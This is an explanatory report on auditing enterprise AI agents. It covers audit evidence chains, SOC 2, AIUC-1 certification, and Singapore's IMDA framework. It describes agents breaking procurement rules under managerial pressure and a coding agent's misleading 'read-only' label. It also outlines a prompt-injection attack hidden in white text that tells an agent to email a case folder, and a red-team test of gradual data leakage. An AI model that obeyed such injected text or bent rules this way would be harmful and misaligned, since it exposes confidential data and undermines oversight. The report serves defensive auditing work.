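# Auditing AI Agents in Enterprises: What a Public Standard Would Need to Cover, and How NIST, FedRAMP and the EU AI Act Relate to It

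## What an AI agent is and what auditing one involves

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, match invoices, change software and send documents. They give the agents accounts, credentials and permission to act. Auditing an agent means checking, against evidence, whether stated requirements about it are met. Private certifiers, the US standards agency NIST, the US government's cloud programme FedRAMP and the European Union now offer, guide or require checks relevant to agents. These checks examine different things, so a buyer can infer little about the others from a pass under one.

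Definitions of an AI agent vary. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the ordinary code that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 is broader and covers any automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and pursues goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) starts from the ISO/IEC definition but treats agency as a matter of degree. A purchasing agent that matches invoices and flags discrepancies without anyone approving the intermediate steps has a high degree of agency, while a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide has very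 little, and a conventional model audit is enough for it. Some writers reserve "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, as in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI site, but NIST uses the term interchangeably with "AI agent".

### An agent in a firm

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs a teaching case that shows the parts of an agent. A firm runs a document agent that may read one matter folder (the file on a single legal matter), summarise it and email documents. A language model does the reading and writing, and standing instructions define its job. One of the agent's tools can send email to anyone, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. Its credentials are permissions, called grants, from the firm's authorisation server, the system that decides what each account may do. Such agents often also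 have a memory, made up of notes from earlier steps or sessions that the software feeds back to the model. An agent also acts for someone, in this case an employee whose account name is Alvarez.

These parts run in a loop. The software sends the model the instructions, the employee's request and any text the task has turned up so far. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as "send this file to this address". If the model requests a tool, the software carries out the request with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. No one specifies in advance which tools the agent will call or in what order. The firm is the deployer because it uses the agent in its own work. The provider is whoever developed the agent and supplies it under its own name. The model often comes from another company.

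### The audit chain

The firm in the teaching case states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor cannot check this statement because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or records. Zhao and colleagues therefore start by setting the scope, which they limit to emails the agent sent to outside addresses, with an attachment, between 1 and 31 March 2026. The verdict doesn't cover emails without attachments, and its readers need to know that.

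The requirement, set by version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, is that every such email fall within a grant that names the recipient and the exact attachment, and that a signed-in person approve the grant before the email is sent. One approval may cover a batch. The control is the safeguard meant to ensure this, here the approval step at the authorisation server. Finding that step in the configuration does not show what happened in March, because a configuration does not record emails.

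The auditor judges conformity from evidence, and it matters which system recorded it. The auditor in the case has three records: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway through which every external email must pass. The auditor checks whether they match. One email on 4 March conforms because the server logged Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient and with the same attachment.

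The auditor cannot clear three other emails. One went to a press address on 6 March after someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but it is a violation because the server's log is complete and contains no grant for it. Another has no grant on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it. The last appears in the gateway's records but not in the agent's log. The agent may have sent it by a route that isn't logged, or a person may have used the same account.

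The auditor and the firm agree on a rule for reaching the verdict before anyone opens the records. Zhao and colleagues allow three outcomes: contradicted, supported and undecidable. One authenticated violation contradicts the March claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that every email in scope was captured and that each one conformed. If the agent's log is the only one, a month with no violations can look identical to a month with one unlogged violation, so no sound rule could return "supported" for either.

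The last step is renewal. A verdict for March under version 3 of P-7 does not cover April, version 4, or the agent after the firm gives it a new tool. Somebody has to decide which changes require a new verdict and how soon it is due.

Zhao and colleagues did not run an agent or test the method, and the case does not cover sampling or the auditor's independence, both of which a professional engagement has to settle. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. In the lowest grade, a team reviews itself. In the next, a separate team under the same management reviews the work, and in the third, an outside firm paid by the audited company does. In the highest grade, another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. The audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today.

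### Five kinds of instrument

People in this field use "standard", "framework" and "certification" loosely, which makes it unclear who can act when a requirement is not met.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Organised guidance on managing risk, which need not contain anything a company can fail | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
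| Audit standard | Requirements precise enough that independent auditors with the same evidence should agree | No one by itself; auditors apply it when a buyer, certifier or regulator demands the audit | The requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, so far as auditors do agree |
| Certification | A formal statement by a body other than the supplier that a product or organisation meets stated requirements | The certifier, which can refuse, suspend or withdraw it | An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate |
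| Government authorisation | An agency's permission to use a system for government work | The agency, which can end the permission | An agency's approval of a cloud service under FedRAMP |
| Law | Binding duties | Regulators and courts | The EU AI Act |

Contracts can blur these distinctions. If a customer writes "the supplier shall follow the NIST framework" into an agreement, the voluntary guidance becomes a promise the customer can sue over. A voluntary certificate becomes compulsory in practice once enough large buyers refuse to sign without it. Something like this happened with the two documents that enterprise buyers now ask for most often.

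### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

A company remains responsible for work it outsources. A health care provider that sends patient data to an analysis firm, for example, can do little to monitor that firm's privacy controls and must rely on someone else's report on them. American accountants already issued one such report, under Statement on Auditing Standards no. 70, but it dealt with controls that affect a customer's financial statements. Customers often asked for it to cover other matters anyway, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded with a new family of reports, including SOC 2, which covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

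A SOC 2 report contains management's description of its system, management's written assertion about its controls, and an accountant's opinion on both. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and their results. Management chooses the services, the categories and the period. Only the security category is compulsory, according to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* by the audit firm Linford & Co. The firm also describes a vendor that assembled its own "SOC 2" with a system description and a list of controls, which was not a SOC 2 report because it had no opinion signed by an accounting firm.

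ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its information security. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls and justify the choice, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certification body checks this and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly visits in between. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that SOC 2 instead leads to an examination report and never to a certificate. The buyer of a certified service usually sees a page with a scope statement, while a buyer with a SOC 2 Type 2 report can read which tests failed.

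Both save labour, because a vendor can use one audit to answer hundreds of customers. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, call SOC 2 the dominant trust standard in North American enterprise software purchasing. They say that collecting evidence for such audits by hand typically took more than a hundred person-hours per cycle, before companies such as Vanta and Drata automated much of it by reading settings from cloud accounts.

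### Why they fit agents poorly

SOC 2 doesn't exclude agents, but it has no criteria specific to AI, so much depends on the auditor's knowledge. Management also sets the scope, so a vendor can hold a clean report that doesn't cover its agent. Bandara and colleagues, who propose a monitoring system of their own, argue that the usual evidence suits stable settings, such as whether a database is encrypted or whether administrators need a second factor to log in. An auditor can check such a setting and expect it to have the same effect tomorrow. With an agent, that expectation fails in several ways.

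An agent can take different actions when given the same input. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, gave an agent built on GPT-5 the same desktop tasks ten times each. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times per task and found that consistency remained low. They had switched off random sampling where the models allowed it, but small differences in how servers batch and compute requests were enough to change results. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in varying order, which is a problem for an auditor who requires approval before sending.

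An agent can also be redirected by prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent will read, intending to make it follow their instructions. Suppose the other side in a legal dispute supplies a document containing a line in white type that tells any AI system to email the whole folder to a certain address. The document agent reads the line, and its email tool accepts any recipient. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", in remarks quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December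 2025, therefore treats the problem as a residual risk that no product can fully remove, and advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

A conventional security audit could miss this kind of attack. No one stole a password, the account was allowed to send email, and an auditor testing the access controls would find them working. A more useful test would check what an injected instruction could make the agent do, for instance whether the email tool can send to any address other than the outside lawyer's.

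Delegation, the passing of limited authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, also complicates access reviews, which list what each person may do. Alvarez may send email, but if the agent sends it in Alvarez's name, the account alone does not show who acted or whether Alvarez agreed to that particular message. An agent's instructions can also conflict. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes simulated procurement agents whose instructions included a regulation requiring environmentally certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. Compliance fell sharply when a manager asked for savings or authorised an exception. An auditor reading only the configuration would have found the rule but not the drop in compliance.

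Finally, the model can change while the code around it stays the same. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described agents that got better or worse after a model update, even though their own team had changed nothing. Providers often offer a model under a general name that points to the current version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluation.

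There is less direct evidence that unannounced changes cause harm. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 Anthropic post-mortem on faults that degraded a model with no change to its interface, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. In their own small trial, code from one model passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary variation would explain the result equally well. Announced changes are also disruptive. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release, so a three-year certificate can easily remain valid after the model that was running during the audit has been retired.

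When NIST asked for comments on agent security, respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a separate regime, according to the count in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

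### Four questions an audit may answer

Agent audits can address three different questions, and much confusion comes from reading an answer to one as an answer to another. The first is whether the organisation is well run. ISO/IEC 27001 addresses this for information security, and a firm can pass with an agent that performs badly, provided it has a working process for noticing and correcting the fault. The second is whether the system is secure. A SOC 2 report provides evidence on this, within the scope management chose, and so does an attempt to break in. The third is whether the agent behaves as specified. To answer this, the auditor needs a specification exact enough that the agent could fail to meet it, along with records of what the agent did or repeated tests of it. The March emails fall under this third question.

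Whether a use is lawful is a separate question. The email to the press address broke the firm's own policy, but that does not make it illegal, and Zhao and colleagues state that a verdict on a policy does not determine legal compliance or liability. An agent can also follow its specification exactly and still break the law because the specification was unlawful. Legality may also depend on facts that inspecting the software would not reveal. For example, a firm that used the document agent's model and code to process job applications instead of case files could have a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

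## AIUC-1: a private certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a set of requirements for AI agents, and a vendor that meets them receives a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 to do for agents roughly what SOC 2 does for cloud services. When the company emerged that July with $15 million from investors, Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to combine insurance with audits and certificates.

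AIUC publishes the requirements and a log of changes, and it updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it. According to Cursor, a maker of coding tools that has gone through the audit, more than a hundred security chiefs and risk leaders from large companies gave input, and MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government), the Cloud Security Alliance and Stanford researchers made technical contributions. Vendors also helped, including UiPath, which sells office automation software and became a "founding technical contributor" in November 2025, four months before it received its own certificate.

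AIUC is still the sole author of AIUC-1. arc42's *AIUC-1* warns that the standard is a commercial initiative of one small company. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares it with SOC 2, which the accountants' institute AICPA governs, and with ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, which accredited bodies certify against. AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors itself, so AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on the company's own authority.

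### What the standard requires

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reproduces the requirements with their controls. Controls headed "should" form the core of a requirement, while those headed "may" are supplemental, and a vendor can leave them out.

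| Domain and number of requirements | Example | Core evidence | Optional additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy (8) | A003: limit the agent's access to data by task, role and context | Configured limits on what data the agent can reach | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent; permissions granted for one subtask only |
| Security (10) | B006: prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised scope | Technical restrictions on services and tools; monitoring and alerts | An isolated environment for running code; checks for unauthorised changes to tools |
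| Safety (12) | C010: have outside experts test for harmful outputs at least every three months | The testers' qualifications and independence; test scope, results and fixes | None |
| Reliability (4) | D003: stop tool calls that take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information | Approved tools and checked parameters; rate limits and transaction caps; records of tool calls | Human approval for sensitive operations |
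| Accountability (15) | E015: log the system's activity | Logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs, with rules on storage and access | Records of delegations and approvals; logs that reveal tampering |
| Society (2) | F002: prevent misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | Results of the model developer's own tests | Monitoring for signs of weapons development |

Five requirements are optional as a whole: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring outputs across risk categories (C008), letting users give feedback and intervene while the agent runs (C009), and establishing a quality management system (E013) and a policy on transparency documents (E017). Which of the others apply depends on what the agent can do and where the vendor deploys it.

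The document agent in the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues illustrates this division. Under D003, an auditor could reasonably ask whether the agent's email tool checks the recipient before sending. But the firm claimed that a person approved every external email, and human approval is optional under D003. Approval records and logs that reveal tampering are also optional, under E015. The firm could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to show who approved what in March.

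AIUC recommended more to the FSB than its own standard requires. It proposed that every agent in scope have a unique identity, that staff be able to pause it or revoke its access, with tests to show this works, and that records include human approvals. In AIUC-1, agent identity and approval records are optional additions, and C009, which covers pausing and stopping, is an optional requirement. AIUC-1 requires plans for handling failures, but gives the ability to freeze the system only as an example. AIUC was writing about financial institutions, where an error can cost more than in many other businesses, but a bank reading the certificate could easily assume that it covers these points.

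The wording also leaves much to the auditor. D003 calls for transaction caps without naming a figure, so one auditor could accept a cap of $500 and another a cap of $50,000. Neither the requirements nor the controls set a failure rate at which an agent fails a test. E004 is unusual in giving a number. It suggests formal approval for changes, such as a new model or a rewritten standing instruction, that move performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction. The vendor itself approves the change, and an outside tester might not examine the altered agent until the next quarterly test.

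Evidence is weakest in the society domain. A vendor can satisfy the core controls there with the model developer's results, so certification need not add new testing. In the safety domain, documents alone can be enough for some requirements, as Zeltser warns, but C010, C011 and C012 require outside tests for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs and customer-defined risks.

### From scope to certificate

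AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser notes, so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agents to submit. The vendor also chooses the tools, data flows and setting that the audit will cover. A useful scope statement would be much more specific than a product name. AIUC itself recommends that an assessment identify the model versions, instructions, tools, credentials, memory and points of human approval, because assessing the model alone cannot show whether the deployed system is under control.

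An accredited auditor and AIUC then carry out separate examinations. The auditor examines governance, policies, processes and the safeguards in use, which the certification firm BSI calls operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, including adversarial tests in which testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave. The auditing firm Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, according to its own announcement (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba moved from provisional to full accreditation that November, according to Sensiba (2026).

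The AIUC submission uses a hypothetical agent that might issue an unauthorised refund to show how auditing and testing fit together. The auditor would inspect the configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits, and the records of its tool calls. The tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report would give the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The institution using the agent is responsible for deciding whether that risk is acceptable.

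AIUC reviews the material from both examinations and issues the certificate. It lasts twelve months, after which the vendor needs a new audit. Technical tests continue every quarter, which is an improvement on a single annual inspection because agents change often. However, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. A vendor whose agent did badly in its June tests could keep showing customers its March certificate unless AIUC withdrew it.

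### UiPath's certificate

UiPath (2026) announced its certification on 9 March 2026, with Schellman as auditor. It covered Agents, the assistant Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts data from documents. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, testers put these products through more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios" involving invented facts, misuse of tools, data leaks, prompt injection and inappropriate content. When UiPath joined as a contributor the previous November, it had described quarterly tests with more than 1,000 scenarios. A buyer comparing certificates from different months may therefore be comparing agents that faced different tests.

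UiPath describes the testers as third-party evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). AIUC says that it conducts the technical evaluations. Both accounts can be true, because AIUC is a third party to UiPath. But the testers are then independent only of the vendor, not of the company that issues the certificate.

The public information covers the names of the products and the auditor, the kinds of risk tested, and the approximate number of scenarios. It doesn't include the failure rate, how serious any failures were, how the scenarios were divided among the three products, or which model versions the testers used. The standard encourages vendors to keep such details private. B001 calls for restricting access to the records of adversarial tests, and B003 calls for limiting what vendors publish about how their systems work. This is reasonable, because a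 list of successful attacks would help future attackers. As a result, customers have to ask UiPath for the report, and everyone else has to trust the result without seeing the report.

Even the full report would leave a gap for many customers, because they configure the products themselves. If a bank connects a UiPath agent to its own payment system and gives it new credentials, no tester will have tried that combination. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate can inform a bank's checks but does not by itself show that the bank has configured and controlled its own use properly.

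### Coding agents and the July 2026 revision

The July 2026 revision dealt with agents that write software. A chatbot's mistake usually reaches a person who can object to it, but a coding agent's mistake can become part of a running program, as *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), a joint article by Lovable and AIUC, explains. Lovable's product lets people without programming skills build applications by describing them.

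Two requirements in the July release address this directly. Under A008, the vendor should detect secrets such as passwords and access keys when users paste them in, keep them out of generated code, and securely store those the agent needs. B010 covers the generated code itself, which should, for example, include the established defence against SQL injection and use proven login components instead of new ones. The vendor should also guard against risky dependencies, for instance by checking that any software package the agent suggests exists before the agent includes it. Models sometimes make up package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install the package.

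These requirements are more concrete than most of the others, and an auditor could check several of them by generating code and reading it. They also show how quickly the certificate's meaning can change, so a buyer needs to know which release the auditor used. UiPath's certificate, for example, dates from March and is not evidence that the company meets the July text.

Lovable (2026) announced its certificate on 22 July, one week after the release and about two months after its joint article with AIUC. A week is very short for an audit, so Lovable had presumably seen the requirements in advance and prepared for them. This is not improper in itself, since standards bodies commonly circulate drafts and need advice from people who build the products, but AIUC was working publicly with a company it was about to assess.

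UiPath described itself as the first certified enterprise automation platform, and Lovable later described itself as the first certified coding agent platform. In November, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in a category is a selling point, which helps explain why vendors sought the certificate before many of their customers could have demanded it.

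### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most consequential issue in the scheme's structure, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC benefits if many vendors can meet the requirements it writes. Whenever it fails a vendor, it risks losing a customer, and it may lose an insurance sale along with the certificate.

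Separate auditing firms only partly reduce the problem, because the vendor chooses the auditor and auditing firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC reports. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed independence scale, an outside firm paid by the company it audits reaches the third of four grades. AIUC-1 auditors also depend on AIUC for accreditation, which makes it awkward for them to criticise its work. Because AIUC runs the technical tests, the auditor has least control over the part of the examination most specific to agents.

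AIUC acknowledges some of this in its submission to the FSB, where it discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance and calls for openness about assessors' conflicts of interest. It also warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 itself, because if its scenarios overlook a type of attack, every certified agent could have the same undetected weakness.

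In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the product as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partnership gives AIUC-1 the support of the profession behind SOC 2, which partly answers the complaint that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's authority alone. The partnership would resolve the conflict of interest only if someone other than AIUC also took over the testing or the decision to certify.

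### Whether insurance rewards strictness

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to test strictly, because AIUC also suffers if it certifies an unsafe agent that then causes an insured loss. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, arguing that an underwriter who puts a price on jailbreaks, hallucinations and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

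Credit ratings are the obvious comparison. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, as Zeltser recalls. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings. The founders do identify a real difference in their reply, because an insurer has to pay claims, whereas a rating agency did not have to repay investors when a highly rated bond failed.

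How much that difference matters depends on who pays the claims. The first policy, for the voice software company ElevenLabs, covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, and TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back it. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that users of Lovable's agent are covered through Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, accept risks and pay the claims. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts the maximum cover at $50 million and also mentions outside insurers.

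AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 and, according to Neely, $40 million in 2026, so a single claim at the maximum would use up nearly everything it had raised. Other insurers would therefore have to bear most of a large loss. The founders' argument is persuasive if AIUC keeps a substantial share of each loss. If it mainly earns fees or commission for arranging policies, its position is closer to that of a rating agency, although a series of costly claims could still drive its partners away.

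Those partners might supply the discipline instead. A Lloyd's syndicate has its own money at stake and can demand test results that the public never sees, but it would have to examine them itself. If it relies on the certificate as proof that an agent is safe, it backs the scheme financially without independently checking the agent.

Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to be strict about harms it does not insure. The ElevenLabs policy covers hallucinations and data leaks, while AIUC-1 also deals with bias, deception and whether users know they are talking to a machine. A failure on any of the last three could do serious harm without producing a claim. Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to be strict about losses above the policy limit, losses the contract excludes, or certified vendors that buy no policy.

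Another difficulty is that insurers can profit from covering risky agents if they price the risk accurately. If testing shows that an agent leaks data more often than its competitors, an insurer can charge more, lower the maximum payment or exclude leaks, and still make money on the policy. The vendor would keep the same certificate that a safer agent gets, and customers would not see the difference. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a stronger reason to test honestly than to set a high bar for passing. Publishing the premium and the exclusions would give buyers some of the missing information.

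The incentive is also weaker because AIUC gains a customer when it issues a certificate, while a serious loss may take years to occur. Insurers have little claims history from which to estimate the likelihood of such a loss. Because many agents run on the same few models, a newly discovered attack could cause losses at many certified companies at once. A good record before the attack would have been a poor guide to that risk.

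The founders' argument is therefore plausible when AIUC bears a meaningful share of an insured loss, and weak otherwise. AIUC could make the argument testable by publishing its share of each loss, the number of vendors it has refused or suspended, and the claims made against certified agents.

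## Singapore's governance framework for companies deploying agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is government guidance for companies that use agents, whether built in-house or bought. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the telecoms and media regulator, wrote it, and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). Version 1.5, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

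An AIUC-1 certificate concerns a vendor's product. IMDA's framework mainly covers what a customer does with the product afterwards, such as giving it credentials, connecting it to a payment system and assigning someone to watch it. IMDA issues no certificate for following the framework, and most of its advice says what organisations "should" or "should consider" doing, but some of the measures are specific enough to audit once a company adopts them.

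| Dimension | An auditor could check as written | Needs a threshold or test first |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding risk in advance | Each agent has a unique identity, tied to someone accountable and recorded in a central system; no agent has wider permissions than the person who authorised it | "Minimum" access for the task; a "tolerable" level of remaining risk |
| Making humans accountable | A person must approve payments and permanent deletions; the system refuses actions when no approver is reachable | How rarely or how quickly approvers can respond before someone investigates; whether requests are "digestible" |
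| Technical controls | The agent can reach only approved tool servers; nobody can delete the records of failures | Accuracy needed before launch; number of repeated tests; size of change that requires a full review |
| End-user responsibility | The interface tells users that they are dealing with an agent and names a human contact | "Sufficient" training; whether staff still have the skills to do the work themselves |

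### Rating an agent's risk

IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. Its "action-space" depends on its tools and permissions, for example whether it can change a database or only read it. Its autonomy depends on its instructions and on how often a person steps in. An agent that must follow a fixed procedure has little autonomy, even if its tools are powerful.

The framework assesses risk by combining the severity of a possible failure with its likelihood. Severity rises if the agent works in a field that tolerates few errors, handles sensitive data, can alter outside systems, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, and exposure to material that outsiders control. Since version 1.5, likelihood also depends on how complex the whole system is and on whether an outside company supplies or runs the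 agent, which limits what the deployer can see.

The document agent in the teaching case would rate high on several of these factors. It reads confidential files, some of which the other side in a dispute may have written, and it sends email to outsiders, which is IMDA's example of a hard-to-reverse action. It would rate lower on other factors because its task is fairly simple and it works alone. IMDA gives no weights or scores, so one company could call this agent high-risk and another medium-risk, and both could say they had followed the framework.

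Companies have to supply the missing scale themselves. Dayos, an automation company whose case study IMDA publishes, scored every type of internal IT request on the severity of an error, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

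An auditor could check whether requests went to the right tier, but would also need to check whether the tiers are defined correctly. Dayos classes everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, Dayos can withdraw the access, but that person may already have read the files. A reviewer audits only a biweekly sample of lowest-tier actions.

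### Human approval and automation bias

IMDA recommends that a person approve an agent's actions at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions (such as payments and deletions), and unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median). Users may add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount. EU law, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

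A checkpoint works only if the approver pays attention. Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far. A more reliable agent can therefore receive less careful supervision, because someone who has approved several hundred sound requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Approvers also pay less attention when requests come too often, an effect known as alert fatigue.

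IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, state the risk, and avoid giving the approver long logs. Approvers should be able to edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and a company can require a written reason for high-risk actions. Approvers also need enough expertise to judge what they see, since an employee who can't program, for example, can't usefully approve code.

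Version 1.5 also recommends measuring how approvers behave. Approvers who rarely reject or change what the agent proposes (a low override rate) may be rubber-stamping, and those who respond very quickly may be fatigued. Companies can also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an approver rejects 2 requests out of 100. If only those 2 were bad, the approver made no mistakes, but if 10 were bad, at least 8 got through. The override rate is 2% in both cases, so a threshold for that rate alone couldn't distinguish them. A company could learn more by planting requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many the approvers catch, much as security teams send fake phishing emails to their own staff. IMDA recommends auditing the effectiveness of oversight but doesn't list this test.

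### Tencent's checkpoints for CodeBuddy

Tencent's cloud division developed CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. The agent can write, test and deploy code, and its default permissions depend on the action. It may read files without asking but must ask before editing them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It must also ask before running a command on the computer, but that approval can become permanent for a project or command. Fetching something from the web also requires approval. For outside tools, rules determine whether an action is allowed, forbidden or requires the agent to ask first.

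Permanent approvals reduce interruptions, but an attacker could try to exploit them. Tencent therefore monitors for suspicious commands and asks for approval again even if the engineer has approved a similar command before. In its example, an engineer has approved a command that downloads documentation. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require new approval.

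CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it explains that it will back up a database by saving a compressed copy in a backup folder, and calls this "a read-only operation" because the original stays unchanged. That is true of the original, but the command also creates a second full copy of the data, which may matter a great deal if the database holds customer records. A hurried engineer could easily see "read-only" and overlook the copy.

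An auditor could verify most of this design by trying each type of action and checking whether CodeBuddy asks for approval. The case study gives no override rates, response times or detection rate for suspicious commands, so an auditor could not tell from it how effective the approvals are. Users and organisations can loosen the defaults for projects they consider low-risk, so the auditor would have to examine each project's settings.

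### Technical controls and testing

IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces over instructions that the model is supposed to follow. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should block its access instead of telling it not to use the tool. For the document agent, this could mean an email tool that can send only to the outside lawyer's address. IMDA accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, take too many forms for fixed rules, and that another model may detect them better.

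IMDA says companies should test before launch whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order, and handles errors. They should examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the result, and repeat the tests. IMDA does not set a number of repetitions or a pass mark, though both matter because an agent can complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt, as the desktop agent described earlier often did.

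One published test has a much clearer pass condition. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal information to employees who were not authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. For example, they logged in as a user restricted to property data, asked questions that led gradually towards a hotel's revenue over several messages, and compared the answers with those an authorised user received. The agent fails if its answer contains any restricted figure, whatever the company's risk appetite.

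In October 2026 IMDA followed the framework with a starter kit for testing agents. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) describes four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then monitor and retest. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. IMDA's earlier *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, written for simpler applications, includes guidance for companies on deciding which scores are good enough.

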